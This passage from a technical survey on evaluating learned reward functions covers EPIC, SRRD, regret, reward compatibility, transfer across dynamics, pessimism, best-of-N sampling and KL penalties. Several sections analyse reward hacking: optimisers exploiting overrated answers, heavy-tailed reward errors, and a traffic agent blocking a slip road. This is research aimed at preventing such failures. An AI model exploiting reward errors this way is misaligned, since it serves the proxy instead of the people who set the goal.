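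Simulations by SRRD's developers favour it. On 20 × 20 grids where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the data covered less than 10% of all transitions. EPIC recognised equivalent rewards almost as badly as a correlation without canonicalisation, and SRRD did much better. In another test, a classifier identified which agent a reward function belonged to by finding the most similar known rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and more accurate than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest where the researchers had added shaping themselves. For combat scenarios in StarCraft II with the game's own score as the reward, accuracy was 76.5% with SRRD and 67.4% with EPIC.

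These tests measure how well a distance recognises an agent by its reward, not how well it predicts regret. Nyanhongo and colleagues do prove that the difference in performance between the resulting policies goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. But SRRD, like EPIC, removes only shaping and scale, so two reward functions can still be far apart under SRRD when they give the same expected reward for each state and action but distribute it differently over next states.

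## Judging a reward by the policies it produces

The distances so far all compare rewards transition by transition, and the usual argument for them is that a small distance guarantees small regret. An evaluator who can measure regret directly doesn't need a distance to bound it. On this view, a learned reward is exactly as good as the policy an optimiser gets from it.

### Regret as the distance

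Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the best-response distance for an observer who watches an agent for T steps and revises an estimate of its reward at every step. If π_t is the optimal policy for the estimate at step t, the distance is

$$D_{BR} = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where R is the true reward. If the estimate never changes, this is ordinary regret over T undiscounted steps.

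In the two-room example, only R2 is at a positive distance from the true reward. Scaling and shaping need no special treatment, but the evaluator needs a rule for ties, where several policies are optimal for the learned reward. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for it, so the regret is 0 if the optimiser goes left and 9 if it goes right. A cautious evaluator uses the larger value.

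In practice, evaluators train a policy on the learned reward and then look at what it does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. On a benchmark with a known true reward, the evaluator records some episodes and averages their true returns. Outside benchmarks, people have to judge the episodes.

### Matching the expert without recovering the reward

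If only the policy matters, perhaps nobody needs an accurate reward at all. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for rewards that are linear in known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). Each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the unknown weights sum to at most 1. Define a policy's feature expectations as

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

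Because the return is linear in the reward, J(π) = w · μ(π). Suppose a policy π̃ has feature expectations within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. Then

$$|J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi_E)| = |w\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the weights have length at most 1. The bound applies to every permitted w, so it holds whichever one is true. The learner has to match k numbers rather than a reward for every transition.

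To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and repeats the following steps.

1. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, train an optimal policy for the reward with those weights and add it to the list.

In the two-room example, let one feature mark room H and the other room T. The expert's feature expectations are (9, 0). If the algorithm starts with the policy that goes right, whose feature expectations are (0, 9), the margin is largest for weights of about 0.71 on H and −0.71 on T. The optimal policy for these weights goes left and matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. This policy has no regret, even though the reward used to find it has an L-infinity distance of 0.71 from the true reward.

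In general the algorithm ends with a list of policies. For any permitted weights, at least one of them earns within ε of the expert's return. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or let the agent choose among them at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

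demonstrations are enough for this to work with probability 1 − δ. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 12,000. The number of states doesn't appear.

The guarantee is relative to the expert, who need not be optimal, so the learned policy may be poor if the expert is. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. If the weights cannot be negative and some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, that policy does better than the expert whatever weights the opponent picks. Their algorithm can therefore produce a policy substantially better than the expert's, and it works even without an expert.

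Both methods rely on the features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward also contains a part e(s) that the features miss, the loss grows by at most a constant times the largest value of |e(s)|. The constant is at most 2/(1 − γ), by the argument in the section on L-infinity distance. The guarantee therefore still depends on the largest error, but only for the part of the reward that the features miss.

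The learner gets a policy for one environment. If a door in that environment closes, matching the expert's old feature expectations may be impossible, and the reward weights found during training have no guarantee of their own.

### How well the expert does under the learned reward

Computing regret takes the true reward, which is usually missing. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles and ask how much return the expert loses according to the learned reward. They call this quantity (non)compatibility:

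$$\bar C(\hat R) = \max_\pi J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_E)$$

This measure is zero exactly when the learned reward belongs to the feasible set. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, the measure equals the best-response distance with the two rewards swapped. The table shows its value for the two-room example, next to the average error under the expert's visits.

| Reward | Expert's learned return | Best learned return | Noncompatibility | Expert-weighted error | True regret |
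|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| R2 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| R3 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| R4 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | up to 9 |

Noncompatibility detects the error in R2, which the expert-weighted error misses completely, and it flags none of the three harmless rewards. It can do this because it uses the dynamics as well as the expert's path. To compute the 18, the evaluator must know that going right leads to T and that the agent can stay there, which recordings of an expert who always goes left don't show.

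The last row shows the main weakness. Every policy is optimal for a reward of zero, including the expert's, so the zero reward is perfectly compatible with any demonstrations but gives the optimiser no guidance. Sometimes it is the only compatible reward. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) show that, for rewards linear in features, this happens if, at every time step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the alternatives. Scaling a reward down also lowers its noncompatibility without changing which policies are optimal. Dividing R2 by 1,000 shrinks its noncompatibility to 0.009, but the optimiser still goes right.

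Small noncompatibility also doesn't imply small regret, as an example from the same paper shows. The expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and so eats the muffin. The table compares three learned rewards.

| Muffin | Cake | Soup | Noncompatibility | Optimiser picks | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 | Cake | 0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Soup | 2 |
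| 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 | Soup | 2 |

The feasible set excludes all three. Noncompatibility improves on this by separating the reward in the first row from the one in the second, but it gives the first and third the same score. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) accept this as a limit of demonstrations, since watching someone who always eats the muffin doesn't show how they feel about soup.

The example also shows that regret isn't a metric or even a pseudometric. It isn't symmetric, because swapping the true reward with the one in the last row changes it from 2 to 0.01. It also violates the triangle inequality. Take a stand-in reward of 1 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 0.99 for the soup. Optimising the stand-in loses nothing under the true reward. Optimising the reward in the last row loses only 0.01 under the stand-in but 2 under the true reward. We therefore can't replace a benchmark's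 true reward with a stand-in merely because optimising the stand-in produces a perfect policy.

### What compatibility buys in large state spaces

The main argument for compatibility is that it takes fewer expert samples to estimate. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) prove that estimating the feasible set takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states, even in a linear MDP where the learner can ask the expert about any state. This is because the expert may act differently in every state, and each choice affects which rewards are feasible. To estimate noncompatibility, the learner needs only the expert's average return, which one unusual choice in a rarely visited state hardly changes.

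Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment without using any reward, so it can later estimate the best achievable return for any given reward. It estimates the expert's return from the demonstrations, using the same feature expectations as Abbeel and Ng. It then subtracts the expert's estimated return from the best achievable one and accepts the reward if the difference is within a given threshold. The table shows how much data is enough to estimate the noncompatibility of every reward to within ε, for episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and d features, omitting logarithmic factors.

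| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, no further structure | H³SA / ε² | H³S²A / ε² |
| Linear MDP | H³d / ε² | H⁵d² / ε² |

With 50 features, the second row is the same for a thousand states as for 10¹⁵. The amount of exploration in the first row is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. However, the paper acknowledges that linear MDPs are a strong assumption, and it includes no experiments.

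*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the theory to experts whose suboptimality lies between two known limits. A lower limit above zero would exclude the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, but an engineer rarely knows how badly an expert performs. The paper also covers data recorded in advance, which may not determine the best achievable return. For such data, it replaces noncompatibility with robust versions that allow for parts of the environment the data don't cover. It leaves an efficient algorithm for recorded data in linear MDPs to future work.

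### Objections to training a policy

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC because they were dissatisfied with the rollout method. One complaint is that it takes too much compute, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. This objection is weak for a single finished reward, since anyone who plans to deploy an agent has to train a policy anyway. It is stronger for someone comparing fifty rewards, or checking a reward repeatedly while it is still being learned.

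They also point out that an optimiser that gets stuck can produce a bad policy even from the true reward. Comparing the agent's and the demonstrator's returns under the learned reward often shows whether the optimiser or the reward is the problem. Suppose the trained agent ends up in room T. If the learned reward is the true reward, the agent earns 0 there and the demonstrator earns 9, so the optimiser has missed a better policy. If the learned reward is R2, the agent earns 18 and the demonstrator earns 9, so the problem is the reward. This check is incomplete, because an optimiser can beat the demonstrator and still be far from the optimum.

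A rollout test can also make a bad reward look good, depending on which policy it uses. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a reward and a policy together. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of it on PointMaze, a task where the agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. The policies trained alongside the rewards had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.19). New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The researchers suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the original policies made, but not on those that a new policy makes while learning. A rollout test should therefore always train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward.

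The most serious objection to a rollout test is that it evaluates the learned reward in only one environment. In the earlier example, the learned reward wrongly ranks C above B, but no rollout test detects the mistake until A closes. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C and learned rewards of 4, 0 and 2.

### Which measures survive a change of dynamics

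The same example shows how the other measures behave when A closes. The STARC distance in the table uses VAL with a random policy and ranges from 0 to 1. EPIC gives A, B and C equal weight throughout.

| Measure | A open | A closed |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
| Noncompatibility | 0 | 2 |
| Average error, expert's visits | 0 | 2 |
| L-infinity distance | 2 | 2 |
| STARC (VAL) | 0.5 | 1 |
| EPIC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

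Regret, noncompatibility and the expert-weighted error all depend on which states some policy visits, so they jump from a perfect score to the worst possible one when the environment changes. Averaging the error over a broader data distribution would have revealed it in advance. But the coverage coefficient that connects such an average to regret depends on which states the new policy visits, and the evaluator doesn't know that until the environment has changed.

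The L-infinity distance stays at 2, and its regret bound of 4 holds in both cases. Closing A requires no new transitions. The bound also holds after a new door opens from H to T only if the maximum includes that jump, which is impossible in training and absent from the data.

STARC is already 0.5 while A is open, because it depends on how the two rewards rank every pair of policies, including those that go to B or C. An engineer who computed it would have seen a problem that the rollout test missed. But its value changes when A closes, so the evaluator must recompute it for each new environment.

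EPIC's value stays the same as long as the evaluator keeps the same coverage distribution, but its bound is weaker than the L-infinity bound. In the two-room example, with a reward of norm 1, the EPIC bound is 640 times the distance, while the L-infinity bound is 20 times the largest error. EPIC is therefore a sensible way to compare rewards when the deployment environment is unknown, but its bound is probably too weak to certify any of them.

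An evaluator who knows the possible environments can still use regret, taking its largest value across them. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, calls a learned reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if its optimal policy loses at most ε in true return under each of them.

### When recovered rewards transfer

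Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask when demonstrations are enough for this. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, which in the standard version earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an expert takes better actions more often but never takes any action with certainty. How often it takes each action therefore shows how much better one action is than another, which determines the reward up to potential shaping. This rules out the zero reward unless the expert is indifferent.

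Shaping that is harmless in one environment can be harmful in another, because its effect on an action's expected reward depends on where the action leads. Earlier work showed that the policies of two experts with the same reward in different environments determine that reward up to a constant, if both policies are known exactly and a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities satisfies a rank condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition isn't enough when the learner knows the policies only approximately.

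Their counterexample has two states, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random and any reward that depends only on the state fits perfectly. In the second, one action in state 0 changes the transition probabilities by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, but when β is small, the negative of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly.

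In a different environment, the agent always moves from state 0 to state 1 and can then choose to stay. At γ = 0.9, with no entropy bonus and each starting state equally likely, staying earns 9.5 on average. A policy that optimises the negated reward leaves state 1 at every opportunity and earns 5, the lowest return of any policy.

What matters is how different the two environments are. In each environment, certain changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour, and these changes form a subspace. Adding a constant belongs to both subspaces. The second principal angle θ between the subspaces measures how close they come to sharing another direction. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, that reward is transferable to any dynamics with an error of at most

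$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

where η and σ depend on the regulariser and the class of rewards. The angle alone multiplies the error by 4 at θ = 60° and by about 3,300 at θ = 2°. The other constants can be much worse. With the usual entropy bonus at weight 1, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound contains a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. (A different regulariser, Tsallis entropy, avoids this exponential factor.) Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case sufficient conditions. In their simulated grid with wind from different directions, transfer did improve as the angle between the experts' environments grew.

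They also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to environments close enough to the original. The result is intuitive, but their proofs need the regulariser. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to get for an expert who simply takes the best action, like the one in the two rooms.

Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses, from a list of environments, where the expert demonstrates. For dynamics on the list, the worst-case loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For other dynamics, the loss has an additional term that depends on directions of the reward that no environment on the list reveals. Reducing this term requires a better list, because more demonstrations don't affect it.

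The most useful environments may be surprising ones. In the maze experiments, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which reveals that all the reachable squares have the same reward. When the method skipped its initial cycle through all the mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as plain cycling did with 100.

They also ran tests on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The ten training environments differed from one another by similar amounts in the "even" column and by varying amounts in the "uneven" column.

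| What the learner used | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Reward, cycling through all ten environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward, one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

In these tests, a reward learned in one environment transferred worse to new environments than a cloned policy did, even though people often justify learning a reward by saying that it will transfer when a cloned policy won't. The experts followed exactly the model of behaviour that the reward learner assumed, which should have favoured the reward.

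## Does a small error survive optimisation?

An average error of 0.01 on the data may come from a reward that is slightly wrong everywhere, or from one that is wrong by 1 on one transition in 100 and right on the rest. Supporters of the L-infinity distance worry that optimisation will produce a policy that repeats the wrong transition. Supporters of average error reply that this does little harm as long as the data contain enough of the transitions the optimised policy takes, and a short inequality shows how much is enough.

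### From average error to regret

Let D be the data distribution, ε the average absolute error under D, and C_π = max d^π(x)/D(x) the coverage coefficient of a policy π. For any policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^\pi}|\hat R(x)-R(x)| = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{d^\pi(x)}{D(x)}\,|\hat R(x)-R(x)| \le C_\pi\,\varepsilon$$

Recall that regret is at most the average error along the optimal policy's path plus the average error along the trained policy's path, divided by 1 − γ. Write C* for the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy π* and Ĉ for that of π̂, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. Then

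$$\text{regret} \le \frac{(C^* + \hat C)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

There is a similar bound for squared error. Let ε₂ be the square root of the average squared error under D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\frac{d^\pi(x)}{D(x)}\,|\hat R(x)-R(x)|\Big] \le \sqrt{\bar C_\pi}\;\varepsilon_2, \qquad \bar C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^\pi}\Big[\frac{d^\pi(x)}{D(x)}\Big]$$

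so the regret is at most (√C̄* + √C̄^)ε₂/(1 − γ), where C̄* and C̄^ are the values of C̄ for π* and π̂. The new coefficient C̄ averages the ratio over the policy's visits instead of taking its maximum, and it can be much smaller. If a policy spends 1% of its time on transitions with a ratio of 1,000 and the rest on transitions with a ratio near 1, then C is 1,000 but C̄ is about 11. Subtracting 1 from C̄ gives the χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

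In the two-room example, suppose that 99% of the data come from the expert, who goes left, and 1% from trajectories that go right. R2 is wrong by 2 on the step from T to T, which makes up 0.9% of the data, so ε is 0.018. The coverage coefficients are C* = 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 and Ĉ = 1/0.01 = 100. The bound is 101.01 × 0.018/0.1 = 18.2, and the actual regret is 9. (The squared-error version gives 20.9.)

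Collecting less right-going data lowers R2's average error without making R2 any safer. If the right-going share is p, the average error is 1.8p and Ĉ is 1/p, so their product is always 1.8. With one right-going trajectory in a million, the average error is 0.0000018 and the regret is still 9.

The average error also limits the largest error, but usually only loosely. Since D(x)|R̂(x) − R(x)| is one term of the sum in ε, no error can exceed ε divided by the smallest data probability. In the example, the rarest possible move is the step from S to T, with probability 0.001, so an average error of 0.018 guarantees only that no error on a possible move exceeds 18. With ten million equally likely transitions, the largest error can be ten million times the average. If the data leave out a transition, the average doesn't limit the error there at all.

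For a regret guarantee, though, the data need to cover only two policies, a good one and the trained one. Engineers can often cover a good policy, for instance by recording an expert. Covering the trained policy in advance is harder, and optimisation steers it towards transitions that the learned reward overvalues.

### Pessimism

The term with Ĉ drops out if the learned reward never exceeds the true one, which is the fact that Zhao and colleagues used for inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers can arrange this on purpose if they know how uncertain the learned reward is. Suppose they have an error bar b(x) for every transition, with |R̂(x) − R(x)| ≤ b(x), and optimise R̂ − b instead of R̂. The new reward is never above the true one, and it is below it by at most 2b(x). Hence

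$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d^{\pi^*}}[b(x)]}{1-\gamma}$$

The error bars may be enormous on transitions that the optimal policy doesn't make. The bound also holds with any other policy in place of π*, if we measure the loss relative to that policy. So when the data cover a decent policy but not the best one, pessimism still finds a policy nearly as good as the decent one.

We can apply it to R2 using 1,000 recorded transitions in the proportions above, with an error bar of 6/√n for a transition recorded n times.

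| Step | Records | R2 | Error bar | R2 minus error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to H | 99 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| H to H | 891 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| S to T | 1 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| T to T | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The learned return is now about 6.6 for going left and −6 for going right, so the optimiser goes left and the regret is 0. The regret is guaranteed to be at most 4.8, and this bound improves with more records of the expert's path, even without more records of room T.

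A pessimistic optimiser will pass up a better policy if there is too little data on it. Pessimism also depends on the error bars being right. Error bars based on the number of records account for random noise in the ratings, but not for a mistake that all the raters make, because collecting more ratings from them doesn't reduce it.

### A preference reward that more data do not fix

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that ordinary preference learning can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds. Their counterexample has a single decision with four actions and a reward that is linear in known features, with true weights of −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second.

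| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

A third feature is 0 for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. People compare a₁ with a₂ n − 1 times and a₂ with a₃ once. Under the usual model of noisy choices, they choose the worse action, a₂, in that single comparison with probability 27%.

When it does, the standard fit to the recorded choices gives the first feature a positive weight, because no other comparison involves that weight. The learned reward then ranks a₁ or a₂ first, and the agent loses at least 1 by choosing it. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected regret is therefore at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The average error on the data still goes to zero as n grows, because the first feature's weight is wrong by at most about 2.6 and this affects only one comparison in n.

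The pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that is plausible given the data and scores each policy by its lowest reward under any of them. The first feature may have a very negative weight, so a₁ and a₂ score badly. These two actions differ only in the second feature, so the other n − 1 comparisons determine its weight accurately. With enough data, the method picks a₄, which appears in none of the comparisons. Its regret is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ. In this setting, the data must cover the features of a good action but need not include the action itself.

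For d features, the proven regret bound is proportional to √(d/n) times a factor for how well the data cover the optimal policy, and no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant. That constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because the better of two very unequal options wins almost every comparison, so it is hard to tell from the results how large the gap is.

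The proof also requires the reward to be linear in known features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest substitutes, including the common practice of penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour.

### Best-of-N sampling

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models, theorists usually treat a whole response as one action. An episode then has a single step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. The reference model is the model before optimisation. Its visit distribution is its distribution over responses, which is also the data distribution if people rate the responses it produces.

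The simplest way to optimise a learned reward in this setting is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that 20% of the responses to a maths question are correct, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are wrong, with a true reward of 0. The learned reward equals the true reward except on a class of wrong answers that makes up 0.1% of responses, where it gives a score of 2. Its average error is 0.002.

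| Samples | Chance that an overrated answer appears | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 88% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

So the same small error is harmless at N = 25 and ruinous at N = 10,000. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so the chance of returning any particular response is at most N times its chance under the reference model. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the average error under best-of-N is at most √N times ε₂. In this example ε₂ is 0.063, so the bound is 0.32 for N = 25 and 2 for N = 1,000.

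Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build a theory on these quantities. They measure the reward model by ε₂, separately for each prompt, and coverage by C̄*, the averaged coefficient of the policy that the algorithm is competing with. Ignoring constant factors, they show that best-of-N has a regret of at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,\bar C^*\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_2)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_2$$

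where R_max is the largest possible reward and N must be large enough relative to C̄*. The first term shrinks as N grows, because good responses become more likely to appear among the samples. The second grows because overrated ones do too. With the best N, the regret is of order ε₂^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-N cannot do better. If ε₂ is 0.001, ε₂^(2/3) is 0.01.

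They also prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that works by drawing responses and scoring them. For any such algorithm and any C̄* of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least ¼√C̄* · ε₂. Pessimism can't avoid this, since it removes only the coefficient of the trained policy. If a good response is one that the reference model rarely gives, the regret can be large even when the average error is very small.

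Their own algorithm reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{\hat R - \lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where β sets the amount of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The resulting distribution has the highest expected learned reward after subtracting β/2 times the χ² divergence from the reference model. The algorithm uses one batch of samples to estimate λ and another to draw from the distribution, accepting or rejecting responses at random. In the maths example with β = 0.2, it multiplies the probability of correct answers by 4.95 and that of overrated ones by 9.95, and drops the other wrong answers. It therefore gives a correct answer 99% of the time. Drawing more samples only brings the algorithm closer to this distribution, whereas in best-of-N it also makes the optimisation more aggressive.

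The ideal β depends on C̄* and ε₂, which nobody knows exactly. Huang and colleagues tested their pessimistic algorithm on maths and science questions with a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. The difference was clearest with the weakest reward model, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also slightly favoured their method, because they chose the best β for it but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

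They suspect that the small differences come from tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. The best policy can then give only correct answers, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, so the largest ratio is no bigger than the average one. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case. The maths example is such a task, and best-of-25 does almost as well on it as the pessimistic algorithm.

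The error measure can also be made sharper. If a rater gives every answer to one prompt three points too many, the squared error on that prompt is 9, but the ranking of the answers is correct. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, therefore subtract each prompt's average reward under the reference model before measuring the squared error. They show that this smaller error also limits regret through coverage, with or without pessimism. Their result suggests training on the differences between scores for the same prompt, which removes whatever part of the reward depends only on the prompt. Fitting the scores themselves can leave an error that more data don't remove. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is better in general, because the differences can be noisier to learn from than the scores when rewards are linear in known features.

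### KL penalties and heavy tails

RLHF usually discourages large departures from the reference model with a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over the trained model's responses, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalises responses that were originally very rare far more heavily.

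The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(R̂/β). This exponential factor can give a few overrated responses most of the probability. In the maths example, the policy answers correctly only 1% of the time with a weight of 0.1, and 78% of the time with the best weight, about 0.3. The χ² penalty reaches 99%. Capping the scores at 1 would remove most of the difference between the two penalties, since overrated answers would then score no higher than correct ones.

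*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines scores that have no cap. Its main result is for heavy-tailed scores, where the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

If the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³, responses scoring above 10,000 have a total probability of one in a trillion. A policy that makes each of these responses a billion times more likely gives one of them once in a thousand times, which adds more than 10 to the average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because the logarithm of a billion is 20.7 and is multiplied by the one-in-a-thousand probability. With a threshold of a million and a probability of one in 100,000, the average score again rises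 by more than 10, and the divergence is only 0.0003.

The new policy behaves like the reference model at least 99.9% of the time. If the enormous scores come from errors in the learned reward, the true return hardly changes. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), the same construction at a threshold of 10,000 would have a KL divergence of about 10. A χ² penalty would be large even in the heavy-tailed case, because the first policy's χ² divergence is about a million.

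Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the true return as high as one likes. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the learned reward is exact for unusually good or bad responses but has errors with standard deviation 2 for ordinary ones. Selecting responses with ever higher learned rewards eventually leaves only ordinary ones with large positive errors, so the average true reward falls back to zero.

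They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that the distributions of scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They then searched for text with extreme scores. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13, so the trick would not have worked with it. A stronger search might find text with a more extreme score, and the experiments provide little evidence about the much larger reward models trained since.

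Even with heavy tails, the trick shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that the result of training depends on the path the optimiser takes, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules the problem out. But bounding a reward can create new errors. If a share-trading agent's reward penalises an enormous loss no more than a moderate one, the agent has no extra reason to avoid the enormous loss. Light tails aren't a complete defence either, since other researchers have seen true quality fall as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are dependent.

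### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the L-infinity distance as a description of realistic reward errors, because useful rewards can be arbitrarily wrong in states that people seldom reach. One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars, where the true aim is to reduce journey times and the proxy, learned or hand-written, is average speed. The two agree well in ordinary traffic. But when average speed is optimised, the self-driving cars block a slip road, so that the motorway flows freely while the cars on the slip road never move.

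They instead measure the correlation r between the learned and true rewards over the visits of a base policy π₀, such as ordinary driving. To see what this guarantees, standardise both rewards by subtracting their means under the base policy's visits and dividing by their standard deviations, σ for the true reward and σ̂ for the learned one. The standardised learned reward is then r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder Z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of Z under another policy's visits is at most the square root of the χ² divergence between the two visit distributions. Rearranging gives

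$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_0}}[R]}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat R]-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi_0}}[\hat R]}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_0})}\right)$$

whenever π makes no transitions that the base policy never makes. The left side is the improvement in true reward. The right side contains the improvement in learned reward, minus a penalty that grows as the new policy moves away from the base policy and disappears if the correlation is perfect. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore optimise the learned reward minus this penalty. If the result is above zero, the true reward must have improved too.

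If the base policy in the two-room example goes left with probability 0.99, its visits match the earlier data, and the correlation between R2 and the true reward is fairly high, at 0.82. Raising the probability of going right by 0.01 raises the learned reward by 0.028 standard deviations and the penalty by 0.058. Lowering it reduces the learned reward and also incurs a penalty. The best policy for the penalised objective is therefore the base policy, which has a true return of 8.91. The penalty prevents a drop to 0, but it also prevents the small remaining improvement to 9. Laidlaw and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement, and they prove that such a guarantee is hard to give in general.

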